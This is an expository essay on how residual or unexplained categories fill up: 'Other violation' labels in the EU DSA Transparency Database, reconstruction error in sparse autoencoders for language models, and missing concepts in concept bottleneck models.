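Ranucci and colleagues argue that platforms may choose "Other violation" so often partly because the list of categories is badly designed, and not just because the option is easy. Their evidence is that GPT-4.1, which has no reporting workload and faces no legal risk, also chose it more often than any substantive category. This argument depends on the model having used the category correctly, and the validation gives reason to doubt that it did.

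One of the researchers, who has no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing GPT-4.1's answers. The model had given at least one category to 60 of them and none to the other 15. The researcher found a category in 37 of the 60 and in none of the 15. About 30% of the model's assignments to substantive categories matched the researcher's. For "Other violation", the researcher rejected 23 of the model's assignments, and the precision was 0.12, which implies that about 3 of 26 were correct. With so few cases, the true precision could be from about 0.02 to 0.30.

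The annotator, who had no compliance burden, chose a substantive category in most of the rejected cases. This counts against the idea that a disinterested reader would default to the catch-all.

### Three explanations for one disagreement

Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why the model and the annotator disagreed. The categories may be indeterminate, so that careful readers could reasonably choose different ones, or either GPT-4.1 or the annotator may have made mistakes. The data look the same in all three cases because they show only that the two labels differ. If several trained annotators worked separately and marked every category tied for best fit, their labels would show a different pattern in each case.

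| What the annotators do | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Agree with one another, but not with GPT-4.1 | Classifier error |
| Agree with one another and with GPT-4.1, but not with the original annotator | Unreliable annotation |
| Split between the same two categories | Indeterminate taxonomy |
| Agree that no substantive category fits | Taxonomy gap |

The annotators should also label a separate audit sample for each type of service. The model may be accurate on a marketplace's rules for sellers but inaccurate on a social network's rules on nudity, and a single precision figure would not show the difference. The 26 "Other violation" labels in the validation sample average about four for each of the study's six service types, and each type would need a hundred or more.

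A repair test, which adds a label for the suspected category, would then show whether that category is missing. Rules on seller verification, account eligibility, advertising formats and developer access could plausibly form such a category, because platforms' terms include them but none of the fourteen substantive categories was written for them. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second required field for the kind of rule, such as harm-based, commercial or procedural. If passages about commercial and procedural rules moved out of "Other violation" when the model had a suitable label for them, and annotators agreed that they belonged together, the list was missing a category.

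### Two labels that are both true

The study's strongest evidence comes from the published list of categories, so it doesn't depend on a classifier. Some sub-categories of "Other violation" cover the same decisions as sub-categories elsewhere on the list.

| Under "Other violation" | Under a substantive category |
|---|---|
| Age-specific restrictions | Age-specific restrictions concerning minors (Protection of minors) |
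| Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform | Prohibited or restricted products (Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products) |

When a marketplace that bans alcohol sales removes a listing for whisky, both labels in the second row apply. Ranucci and colleagues also count "Adult sexual material" and "Nudity" as duplicates, partly of "Cyber violence". This is less convincing, because the sexual material in "Cyber violence" is intimate material shared without consent. Ordinary pornography that a platform doesn't allow has no obvious place except "Other violation".

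An overlap, where at least two categories cover the same item, can fill a residual category just as a gap can. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 listings, half of them for alcohol, and files the alcohol listings under prohibited products. If it later files the same kind of listing under "Other violation", the share of removals in that category rises by 50 percentage points, although every listing had a correct category before the change. A new category for alcohol would add a third true label, so the marketplace would still need a rule for which one to use.

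The European Commission's instructions for the periodic transparency reports require specific categories to take precedence over general ones, and allow "Other violation" only for content that falls under none of the fourteen substantive categories. Ranucci and colleagues write that platforms have no such rule, and they don't mention it in their description of GPT-4.1's prompt. The database does not enforce the rule technically, so a platform can submit any category on the list. Ranucci and colleagues could add the rule to the prompt and run the same passages again. If most of the 1,330 "Other violation" assignments disappeared and the passages kept a substantive category, overlap between categories would be the main explanation for the model's use of "Other violation".

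Substantive categories overlap too. GPT-4.1 assigned "Cyber violence against women" 19 times, and in 18 of those cases it also assigned "Cyber violence". Platforms usually write their rules in gender-neutral language, so a rule against harassment fits the general category even when most of the victims are women. A moderator who sees the post may be able to choose the narrower category.

### Reporting convenience

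A residual category can also fill up because using it takes less work than choosing a specific one. Each platform has its own rules and has to match them to the Commission's list. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of social media platforms, about 83% of YouTube's statements had the optional keyword "other". YouTube said its "mapping has not yet been completed", so the list may already have had a suitable keyword for every one of those decisions.

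The explanations in the statements show similar shortcuts. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used another in 98.5%. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that a broad category may also seem safer to a platform worried about enforcement, because it is harder to prove wrong.

Platforms may choose "other" because the list lacks the value they need or because it is convenient, and the field for content type shows how these can look the same. The field offers values such as text, image, video and product, plus "other". In the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram chose "other" for more than 75% of their statements, and Pinterest chose it for all of them. Platforms that choose "other" in this field must describe the content. Facebook and Instagram wrote that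 the restricted items were accounts, and the list has no value for accounts, so their answers point to a gap. Pinterest mostly wrote "Pin", its name for a post, although a Pin may be an image or a video and the list has values for both.

Outsiders can run a similar check on "Other violation", because a platform that cites its terms must also name the rule in a text field. If TikTok chose "Other violation" but cited its "Harassment and Bullying" rule, the list would already have a better category, so the likely cause would be convenience or a poor mapping of TikTok's rules to the list. If a marketplace chose "Other violation" and cited a seller-verification rule, a missing category would be more likely.

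### The effect of who is reporting

The same list applies to shops, social networks, pornography sites and an encyclopedia, whose rules cover very different things. For each type of service, the table shows what percentage of assignments to the fourteen substantive categories in the GPT-4.1 data went to each of four categories. These percentages add up to the study's totals for each category. I left out some percentages in the study's text because they differ from these.

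| Service type | Number of assignments | Unsafe or prohibited products | Consumer information | Protection of minors | Civic discourse or elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 1,806 | 20.5% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Meta's services | 377 | 8.8% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Other social media | 1,625 | 15.8% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Search and technology | 641 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 9.8% | 2.5% |
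| Adult sites | 281 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com and Wikipedia | 129 | 0.8% | 28.7% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

The model's low precision makes the exact values unreliable, but is unlikely to explain contrasts as large as the one between marketplaces and adult sites on unsafe products. For Wikipedia, the model found text for only two of the fourteen categories. A list can therefore fit one service well and another badly, and the overall residual share depends on how much each service reports.

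In the November 2023 data, Google Shopping filed 52% of all statements and LinkedIn 0.003%. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a private compilation of the Commission's data, puts Google Shopping's removals of product listings at hundreds of millions a month. If Google Shopping filed 60% of its statements under "Other violation" and every other platform filed 20%, the overall "Other violation" share would be about 41%. If Google Shopping's share of all statements then fell from 52% to 30%, the overall "Other violation" share would fall to 32% because the mix of platforms had changed, even though no platform's reporting had improved.

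Irregular filing can have the same effect over short periods. Pinterest filed more than a quarter of the 630 million statements that Trujillo and colleagues studied. It filed none for 16 days in October 2025, then caught up the following week. Some decisions may never reach the database. In its transparency report, YouTube counted 30 million decisions about user content that it took on its own initiative under its terms, but its statements in the database covered only 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. If the missing decisions concern different subjects from the filed ones, YouTube's category shares in the database are misleading even when every label is correct.

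### What the 2025 revision changed

On 1 July 2025, the Commission changed the database's categories to match those in the transparency reports. The changelog in the European Commission's *API and Schema* shows that "Scope of platform service" became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a much broader description. The Commission also removed the high-level category "Pornography or sexualized content" and made adult sexual material and nudity sub-categories of "Other violation".

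This change alone could make "Other violation" grow. If Pinterest still removed the same mix of content as in November 2023 and classified ordinary adult material as the new list suggests, around 87% of its statements could now fall into that category. Someone comparing the database before and after July 2025 might then think that Pinterest's reporting had become vaguer or that users had begun posting something new.

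The sources here don't show how much the residual category's share changed. The Commission's website gives only the current ranking of categories, and Trujillo and colleagues studied the period after the revision but didn't compare the category's share with its share in the months before.

Researchers could estimate the effect using the text field where platforms cite the rule they applied. A platform that cited "Adult content" in both June and July 2025 was probably applying the same rule, so any change in the category for those statements would come from the new list or from the platform's mapping to it. This is similar to double coding, but it compares matched groups of decisions instead of identical ones. It would not work for Facebook if the platform still cites section 3.2 of its terms of service for every terms violation, as it did in 2023.

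## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained inside language models

In the cases so far, people wrote the list of categories. Researchers who study the inner workings of a language model often don't know which categories to write, so they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns its own list from the model's activity. The list always misses part of that activity, and the missed part can grow for the same three reasons that a residual category does.

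### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as an *activation*, a vector of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, an activation has 768 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it often depends on several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few *features*. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the full set of learned directions is the *dictionary*. One feature might be active on text about sports, and another on text about Germany.

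The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds the active features together:

*f = σ(Ex + b)*

*x̂ = Df + c*

Here *x* is the activation, *f* lists the strengths of the features, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The function *σ* sets low values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The *reconstruction error* is whatever the sum misses, *x − x̂*. Training minimises

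*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)*

The first term is the squared length of the error. *S* is a penalty that grows as more features are active or their strengths increase, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features.

For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1, 1) and the dictionary has only two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1). The error's squared length is 1 and the activation's is 6, so 17% of the activation's squared length is unexplained. If the encoder gives the first feature a strength of 1.5 instead of 2, the unexplained part rises to 21%. Adding the direction (0, 0, 1) to the dictionary would remove the 17%, but removing the other 4 points would require a better encoder.

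### The error as a residual category

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary corresponds to the taxonomy, its encoder to the classifier, and its reconstruction error to the residual category. A feature missing from the dictionary is like a missing category, and an encoder that activates the wrong features, or the right ones at the wrong strength, is like a classifier making errors. Text unlike the training text corresponds to a change in users. Like a change in users, it can contribute to both of the other problems, because it may need features that the dictionary lacks and may lead the encoder to make more mistakes.

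The error is an imperfect parallel to the residual category because a request either has a category or doesn't, but a sparse autoencoder explains almost every activation in part. Calculating an out-of-category rate for activations would require choosing a cutoff for the error, and the rate would depend on that cutoff. Researchers usually measure the error by the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is its share of the total variation in the activations.

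People also can't audit a sample by hand. They can read a request and decide whether a category covers it, but they can't look at 768 numbers and say which features should be active. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by using concepts that people name in advance and can correct by hand, but an autoencoder's features have no names until someone interprets them.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error contains more information than a label such as "other", because it is a vector and researchers can look for patterns in it.

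### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such patterns in 329 autoencoders for three open language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders' dictionary sizes included about 16,000 and 131,000 features. The researchers ran the models on 300 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of these, predicting each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and tested it on the rest.

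The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar prediction of the error's squared length alone explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length. Neither prediction would work if the error were pure noise.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries left less total error, but the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same when the number of active features did not change much. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that, so the unpredictable part is 10% of the variance. If a larger dictionary leaves 16%, the unpredictable part would still be about 10%, so only the predictable part shrinks, from 10% to about 6%. In other layers, the unpredictable part also fell a little as dictionaries grew.

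Engels and colleagues explain this by treating the error as a sum of three components:

*error = absent features + dense part + introduced error*

Absent features are those the model uses but the dictionary lacks. The dense part is anything in the activation, such as noise, that is not a sum of a few features, so no sparse dictionary could learn it. Introduced error arises when the autoencoder gets the strengths or directions of features in the dictionary slightly wrong.

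They attribute the predictable part of the error mainly to absent features and the dense part. A feature absent from the dictionary but with its own direction is still present in the activation, so a linear map can pick it out. The predictable error should therefore shrink as a dictionary grows and includes more features, and it does. The researchers' fitted curves suggest that some of this error would remain even with a very large dictionary, and they take this remainder to be the dense part. They attribute the unpredictable part mainly to introduced error, which they assume a linear map can't predict because it depends on the encoder's nonlinear step *σ*.

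This attribution is a hypothesis, because nobody knows the model's true features. To test it, Engels and colleagues created activations with known components. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and passed them through the autoencoder again. They switched off some features to simulate absent ones, added noise to the input to simulate the dense part, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. But when they built activations from random directions, the method gave misleading results even without noise, so it depends on real features being arranged much like the ones the autoencoder has learned.

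They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one 16,000-feature dictionary. If the predictable part contains more unlearned features, a new autoencoder should learn it more easily. The autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences support the hypothesis but are small, so both parts probably have the same causes in different proportions.

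Some of the predictable error also comes from the autoencoder. The Gemma autoencoders' reconstructions are about 10% too short, and a linear map can partly correct this. If that were all the map did, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity of 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so the map was also predicting something else. Still, a team can't treat all of the predictable error as a measure of missing features.

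### Adding features from a larger dictionary

A repair test checks more directly for a missing feature by adding it and seeing whether the error falls. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) does this through *feature stitching*, which takes candidate features from a larger dictionary and adds them to a smaller one trained on the same model.

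If an added feature lowers the error, Leask and colleagues call it novel, because it contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had something similar, and the sum now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction feature and must remove its counterpart before using it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2 Small, features usually lowered the error if their similarity to the closest match in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

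In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The table gives the average squared error of both dictionaries on text where this feature was inactive and on text where it was active.

| Dictionary | "Make sure" inactive | "Make sure" active | Increase |
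|---|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

The smaller dictionary has much more error on text with "make sure", but the larger one, which has the feature, also has above-average error on such text. About half of the smaller dictionary's increase therefore occurs even when the feature is available. A researcher who saw only the smaller dictionary's results would have attributed the whole increase to the missing feature, but the other half is a better estimate of its effect.

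Adding all the larger dictionary's features that had no close match in the smaller one lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Replacing the smaller dictionary with the larger one lowered it by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22. Missing features therefore explain roughly half of the difference in error, and the rest comes from better versions of features that both dictionaries have.

Stitched dictionaries have more active features on average, which could by itself lower the error. The reconstruction features serve as a control, much like the decoy categories in a repair test. Adding them also increases the number of active features but tends to raise the error, so extra features don't help unless they contain new information.

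Leask and colleagues found the same two kinds of feature in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, although the best similarity cutoff for that model was 0.4. A team therefore can't reuse one model's cutoff on another without checking it.

Stitching can find only features that some larger dictionary has already learned. The largest GPT-2 dictionary in the study had 98,304 features, 128 times as many as the smallest, and its error was still 42% of the smallest dictionary's. Stitching doesn't show how much of that remaining error comes from features missing from every dictionary.

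### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

The encoder can also fail when every necessary feature is in the dictionary. It has to compute all the strengths in one step, with a single matrix multiplication followed by *σ*. A slower method, *sparse coding*, searches for the best combination of features separately for each activation. The encoder's shortfall compared with the best possible choice is its *amortisation gap*. (The name comes from "amortised" inference, in which a system learns a quick general rule during training to avoid a new search for every input.)

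A small example shows why one step may not be enough. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two features are active at once. Every point in the plane is then a sum of one or two of the directions in exactly one way, so a search can always find the right features. To report the first feature's strength correctly, the encoder needs weights that give zero for the other two directions. But the three directions add up to zero, so the first is the opposite of the other two combined, and those weights must give zero for it as well.

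*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If there are more features than dimensions, and few enough are active for a search to recover them, a standard encoder can't recover them all correctly. The proof covers every possible combination of a limited number of features. An encoder may still do well on the combinations common in real text, so the proof alone doesn't show that the gap between the encoder and the search is large in practice.

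O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on data they created from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When they gave each method the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer estimated feature strengths that correlated nearly 10% better with the true ones than the standard encoder's estimates did. A search that started from the standard encoder's answer did best. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. But the features in these tests were active independently of one another, which is unlikely to be true of concepts in text.

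In a comparison of encoders on GPT-2 activations, the encoder with an extra layer had a slightly lower error, 0.055 compared with 0.061, with fewer active features. But each method had learned its own dictionary, so the lower error could also have come from a better dictionary.

In a test on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's learned directions fixed and replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a search that adds features one at a time and adjusts their strengths. For each activation, the search used the same number of features as the encoder. The unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the part that a linear map can't predict hardly changed.

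The result suggests that the encoder's choice of features causes only a small part of the error in this model. It is also some evidence against the explanation that the unpredictable part is mainly error the autoencoder introduces, because a better choice of features should have reduced that kind of error. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search fixed easy mistakes that a linear map could already predict, such as feature strengths that were uniformly too low.

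The two findings are compatible if most of the introduced error comes from slightly wrong dictionary directions, which a search over frozen directions can't correct. Gradient pursuit may also have missed better combinations of features, because it chooses them greedily and an early choice can rule out a better set later. The test therefore gives only a minimum for the encoder's share of the error.

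### Training on medical text only

The remaining cause is a mismatch between the text the autoencoder was trained on and the text it now receives. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and after training on general text, most of them represent common patterns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) mentions an earlier test of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that could list every London borough. A dictionary of 34 million features for that model had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test doesn't depend on reconstruction error, because the researchers already knew the full list of boroughs.

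To see whether a narrower subject would help, the team at the company Parsed trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical question-answer pairs. They compared these with Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on general text for the same Gemma 2 models. On medical text, the specialised autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at a similar number of active features. They also left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. On Engels and colleagues' interpretation, this should happen when a dictionary gains the features it lacked.

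The features also fit this explanation. The medical dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope features active on the same text included ones for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get".

Some of the improvement may have come from testing the specialised autoencoders on text they had already seen. They were trained on 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, and the researchers don't describe a separate set of test questions. All the examples also had the same layout, which would make them easier to reconstruct than the notes and letters that doctors write.

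Even with new test questions, the comparison couldn't distinguish a missing feature from a poor encoder, because specialised training changes both the dictionary and the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a study of image models, points out that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. If an encoder was trained on general text, its training may have included too few examples of medical features that its dictionary contains.

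The two earlier tests could separate these explanations. A researcher could freeze Gemma Scope's dictionary and search for the features that best reconstruct new medical text. If the error fell almost to that of the specialised autoencoder, the general dictionary already had the necessary features and its encoder was choosing them badly. If the error stayed high, the researcher could stitch the medical features into the general dictionary to see which supplied the missing information.

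The medical study also mentions that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text had no features for a chatbot's refusal to answer, while ones trained on chat data did. A team monitoring refusals with the first kind would have no refusal feature to count, however low the average error on web text was.

### Errors on unfamiliar text

Unfamiliar text can change an autoencoder's output even when it contains no new concept. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple children's stories with no spelling mistakes, then trained autoencoders on its activations. They added typos to some of the stories and counted how many different features became active. In one layer, the count rose steadily with the number of typos, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. Unfamiliar text often raised the reconstruction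 error too.

Adding typos to a story doesn't change its subject, so a new feature for that subject would not help, as with the cartoon of a cat. But the typos did affect the language model itself. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words in exam questions cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The typos therefore probably changed the activations, and the extra features may partly be accurate descriptions of the disrupted activations rather than mistakes by the encoder.

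Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs of unfamiliar text in one score:

*score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + sum over features of: fᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)*

Here *s* is the median squared error on the training text, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share of training examples on which it was active. The second term gives rare features more weight. A feature active on 1% of the examples counts about twice as much as an equally strong one active on 10%, because the logarithms are 4.6 and 2.2.

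A single score is convenient for an alarm, but a team looking for the cause should report the two terms separately. A rare concept that the dictionary covers well would raise the second term and leave the first unchanged. A missing feature would tend to raise the first, though it may raise both if the encoder activates several related features in its place. An autoencoder that always keeps the *k* strongest features can't activate more of them on strange text, so such text can be detected only from the error or from which features are active.

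Researchers can also ignore the error and look only at which features are active. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, comparing the features active on each new image with the average for the class the classifier predicted. The method detected both images of new kinds of object and altered images of familiar ones, so a warning from it doesn't show whether a category is missing.

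Knowing which layer showed the clearest difference also wasn't enough to tell new objects from known objects that looked different. Blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, but the final layer was best for both a collection of new objects and a collection of known objects in unusual styles.

Updating the language model can also raise the error, because the dictionary was built for the old version's activations. A team can check this with a form of double coding, by running the same saved texts through both versions of the model and applying the old autoencoder to each. To learn whether the new version uses new concepts or represents the old ones in different directions, the team would also need to train a dictionary on the new version and compare its features with the old dictionary's.

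### Whether a correct list of features exists

Calling a feature "missing" assumes that the dictionary ought to have it. Leask and colleagues doubt that there is one correct list of features, and their argument starts from how training rewards sparsity. A network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary for it might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and would use only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no extra information.

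The nine-feature dictionary reconstructs every coloured shape with zero error, but it has no feature for "blue", which someone who wanted to monitor that concept would consider missing. Conversely, if the six-feature dictionary could use only one feature at a time, it would leave an error on every blue square even though it has features for both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in a real model. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. With 2,304 simpler directions and about four active at a time, the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the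 time, against 20% by chance. Many features are therefore partly combinations of simpler directions, though nearly half of the variance remained unexplained.

Results are mixed on whether dictionaries of the same size learn the same features. In Leask and colleagues' comparison, 94% of the features in one GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another of equal size. But the medical study cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn substantially different features if they start from different random values. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models or different rules for what counts as a match.

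Suresh and colleagues reply that the space the features cover together is consistent, even if individual features vary. This supports using the error and the number of active features as overall measures, since neither depends on what a single feature means, but it is weaker support for calling a particular feature missing. Their small model has activations of 512 numbers and dictionaries of 4,096 directions, which can easily cover the whole space. Two dictionaries could therefore both cover it and still divide it into very different features.

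Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They tested how well a single feature could predict known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, and found that the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy varied across datasets. Similarly, whether the general-knowledge questions in CLINC150 needed a category depended on the purpose.

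A monitoring team can compare reconstruction error from month to month without a correct list of features, as long as it keeps the dictionary, the encoder and the limit on active features the same. If the error rises, someone has to read the texts where it rose and decide whether they call for a new feature, given what the team wants to detect.

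## Concept bottleneck models and correcting concepts by hand

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a *concept bottleneck model* has to reach its answer through concepts that people have named. A person can replace the model's predicted concept values with the correct ones and see whether the answer improves.

### From picture to concepts to label

The model works in two steps:

*ĉ = g(x)*

*ŷ = f(ĉ)*

Here *x* is a picture. The concept predictor *g* gives it a score for each named concept, such as "black wings", and the label step *f* computes the label *ŷ* from those scores alone. The list of concepts is the taxonomy, and *g* is the classifier. There is no residual category, because every picture gets a score for every concept and then a label. A missing concept therefore shows up only as wrong labels, which a bad concept predictor or a bad label step can also produce.

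Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this older idea on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

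The researchers trained the two steps in three ways. In the independent version, the label step learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores of a finished concept predictor. In the joint version, both steps learn together, so the scores can shift in whatever way helps predict the label.

| Model | Wrong species | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
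| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network trained without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Restricting the model to ten concepts did not make its predictions worse on the X-rays, but restricting it to 112 concepts on the birds lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bird list may have lacked a concept the model needed, or the concept predictor may have made too many mistakes. In the independent and sequential versions, the predictor got 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, or about four of the 112 in each photograph.

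### Replacing predicted concepts with true ones

To find out how much the concept predictor's mistakes mattered, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects them. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, so those two scores were responsible for roughly a quarter of the error. The bird labels also improved substantially, but only after the simulated expert had corrected several groups of concepts. The expert corrected the groups in random order, and many were irrelevant to the species in question.

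The bird result probably overstates what an expert could achieve. Crowd workers had labelled the concepts inconsistently (one might call a belly red and another reddish brown), so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the concepts that most of its photographs had. The "true" concepts therefore depended on the species, which the model was supposed to predict. They acknowledge that the results are optimistic.

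Replacing predicted concepts with their true values can even make the predicted label less accurate. One jointly trained X-ray model, trained mainly to get the grade right, had a slightly larger error after the corrections. Its concept scores no longer matched their named concepts, and its label step had adapted to those scores. A team using the corrections to diagnose this model might wrongly conclude that the concept predictor was fine and the concept list was too short.

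### Three birds with three different faults

Suppose a concept list contains black feathers, yellow beak and white belly. A model labels three photographs as crows, but they show a blackbird, a magpie and a raven.

| Bird | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Label from true concepts | Label after retraining the label step | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | Black feathers | Black feathers, yellow beak | Blackbird | Blackbird | Concept predictor |
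| Magpie | Black feathers, white belly | Black feathers, white belly | Crow | Magpie | Label step |
| Raven | Black feathers | Black feathers | Crow | Crow | List of concepts |

The blackbird's label was wrong because the concept predictor missed the yellow beak. The magpie's concepts were already right, and retraining the label step on true concepts corrects its label. Retraining can't help with the raven, because a crow has the same true concepts. If the model learned to predict "raven" for that combination, it would mislabel crows. Ravens have a wedge-shaped tail and crows don't, so adding that concept would separate them.

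Two faults can affect the same photograph. If the concept predictor had also wrongly predicted a yellow beak for the raven, the model might have called it a blackbird, and correcting the beak would have changed the answer to "crow". The team should therefore correct all the concepts before deciding on a cause.

### Telling a gap from a bad label step

Independent training already includes the second check, because its label step learns from true concepts. When Koh and colleagues corrected all ten X-ray concepts, the independent model had lower error than the sequential and joint models. All three label steps received the same corrected concepts, so the extra error in the sequential and joint models came from their label steps.

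A retrained label step can still be too simple. The X-ray models used a small neural network for this step. Replacing it with a linear model, which only adds up weighted concepts, made corrections less helpful, even though the concepts were the same and the accuracy before correction was similar. The researchers could not explain this. A team that tried only the linear version would have blamed the concept list for errors that a better label step could fix.

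The identical-concepts test avoids this problem. The team groups items that have the same true concepts and looks for groups with more than one correct label. No label step can get every item in such a group right, so the best it can do is give the most common label. Suppose 100 birds have black feathers and no other concept on the list, and 70 are crows and 30 are ravens. Another 100 birds have combinations of concepts that each belong to a single species. The best possible accuracy is then (70 + 100) / 200, or 85%, so the gap in the concept list lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points on this sample.

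Koh and colleagues encountered such a case while preparing the X-rays. The original scale runs from grade 0 to grade 4, but radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in people who reached at least grade 2 in one knee. For everyone else, the researchers recorded those concepts as absent. Most X-rays with grade 0 then had the same recorded concepts as those with grade 1, so the researchers merged the two grades. The list of concepts might still have distinguished them, since it included bone spurs, which nobody had assessed in these knees.

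Two items can also have the same concepts and different labels because experts disagree about the label. Information theory separates this from a gap:

*H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C)*

The left side is the uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains once the true concepts *C* are known. The first term on the right is the part that the picture *X* could resolve, and the second is the part that would remain even with the picture. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a list of concepts incomplete if the left side is above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the first term on the right instead. That term is more useful for deciding whether to add a concept, because no new concept can settle a case where two radiologists would grade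 the same X-ray differently. Someone should therefore look at both pictures in each matching pair and try to name a difference between them, which becomes the candidate concept.

Finding no matching pairs is weak evidence that the list of concepts is complete. 112 yes-or-no concepts allow 2¹¹² combinations, so few photographs would match if people labelled each one separately. In the bird data, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so the test can reveal a missing concept only where two species have the same answers to all 112.

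If the concept list is long, the team can instead train label steps on the true concepts and compare the best one with a network that sees the whole picture. If the network does better, the picture probably contains something useful that the list lacks. The network would also do better if the label step were too simple, so the team should try several kinds.

### How a model can hide its own gap

The diagnosis assumes that each score carries information only about its own concept. When a score also carries other information, researchers call it *leakage*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces the problem to soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The concept predictor might give "black feathers" a score of 0.97 for ravens and 0.93 for crows. Both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the label step can learn to answer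 "raven" when the score is above 0.95. The model then tells the two species apart even though no concept on the list separates them.

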